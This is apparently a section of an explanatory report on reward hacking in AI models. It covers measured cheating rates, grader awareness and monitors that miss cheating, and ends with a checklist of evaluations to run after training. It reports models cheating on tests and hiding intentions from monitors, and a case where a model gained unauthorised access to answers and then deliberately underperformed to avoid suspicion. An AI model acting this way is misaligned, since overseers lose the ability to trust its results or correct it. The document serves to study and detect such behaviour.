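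Other evidence is less encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests and treats its results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. A Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, these differences could easily be due to chance, so they show no clear decline across the three releases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. The overview predates GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Neon.

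### Why less visible cheating may not mean better aims

A lower cheating rate is useful whatever causes it, since users get more of the work they asked for, but it is weaker evidence about what the model will do when nobody is checking. A reward-seeking model that expects the grader to punish cheating will avoid cheating during a test, just as a model that follows its developers' intentions would. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 read a prompt describing a conflict between users and the grader, treated it as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

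Models can also consider the grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these, neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading. They also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

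Cheating is hard to find in long transcripts. In Meta's HackBench, described in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), models must locate the cheating commands in 169 transcripts of AI research agents. A transcript contains 264 commands on average, and typically only one involves cheating. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 of 64.88, and all but one of the others scored below 53. A fall in the measured cheating rate could therefore partly reflect cheating that the monitors no longer catch. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can make cheating even harder to detect, because the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour.

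### Checks to run after training

Developers should run the same checks on the starting model, several checkpoints and the final model. A control run in environments without known exploits also helps, because Khursheed and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on ordinary bug-fixing tasks could raise the rate of lying too. The checks should cover:

1. **Cheating on new tasks.** Some tasks should be impossible to pass honestly, and some should be unlike anything in training. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants detectable exploits in terminal and coding tasks, so a program can count cheating without relying on a judge.
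2. **Behaviour that the reward never scored.** This includes honesty, sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, in agentic tasks as well as chat. Chat tests alone would have missed much of the misalignment that remained in Anthropic's model after safety training.
3. **Hidden triggers.** Developers should repeat these tests with prompts that resemble the training environments, and with any inoculation line both present and absent. They should also reword harmful requests, since the model trained on maths-style requests still refused almost all plain ones.
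4. **Dependence on the grader.** The two-copy test is the most direct measure, but it requires fine-tuning each copy on about 20 million tokens. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is cheaper, though a capable model may recognise the test.
5. **Missed cheating.** Developers should measure what share of known exploits their monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 2%, separately for the old and new models. People should also read some high-scoring transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. Asking the model whether it cheated isn't enough, because the models in AISI's study didn't always admit it.

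If other misbehaviour rises along with cheating, the safest response is to return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread, fix the environment and train again. More chat-based safety training could improve the test results without removing the misbehaviour in agentic tasks. Inoculation prompting is better kept for exploits that developers suspect but can't find or remove, and they then need to rerun the trigger tests before release.
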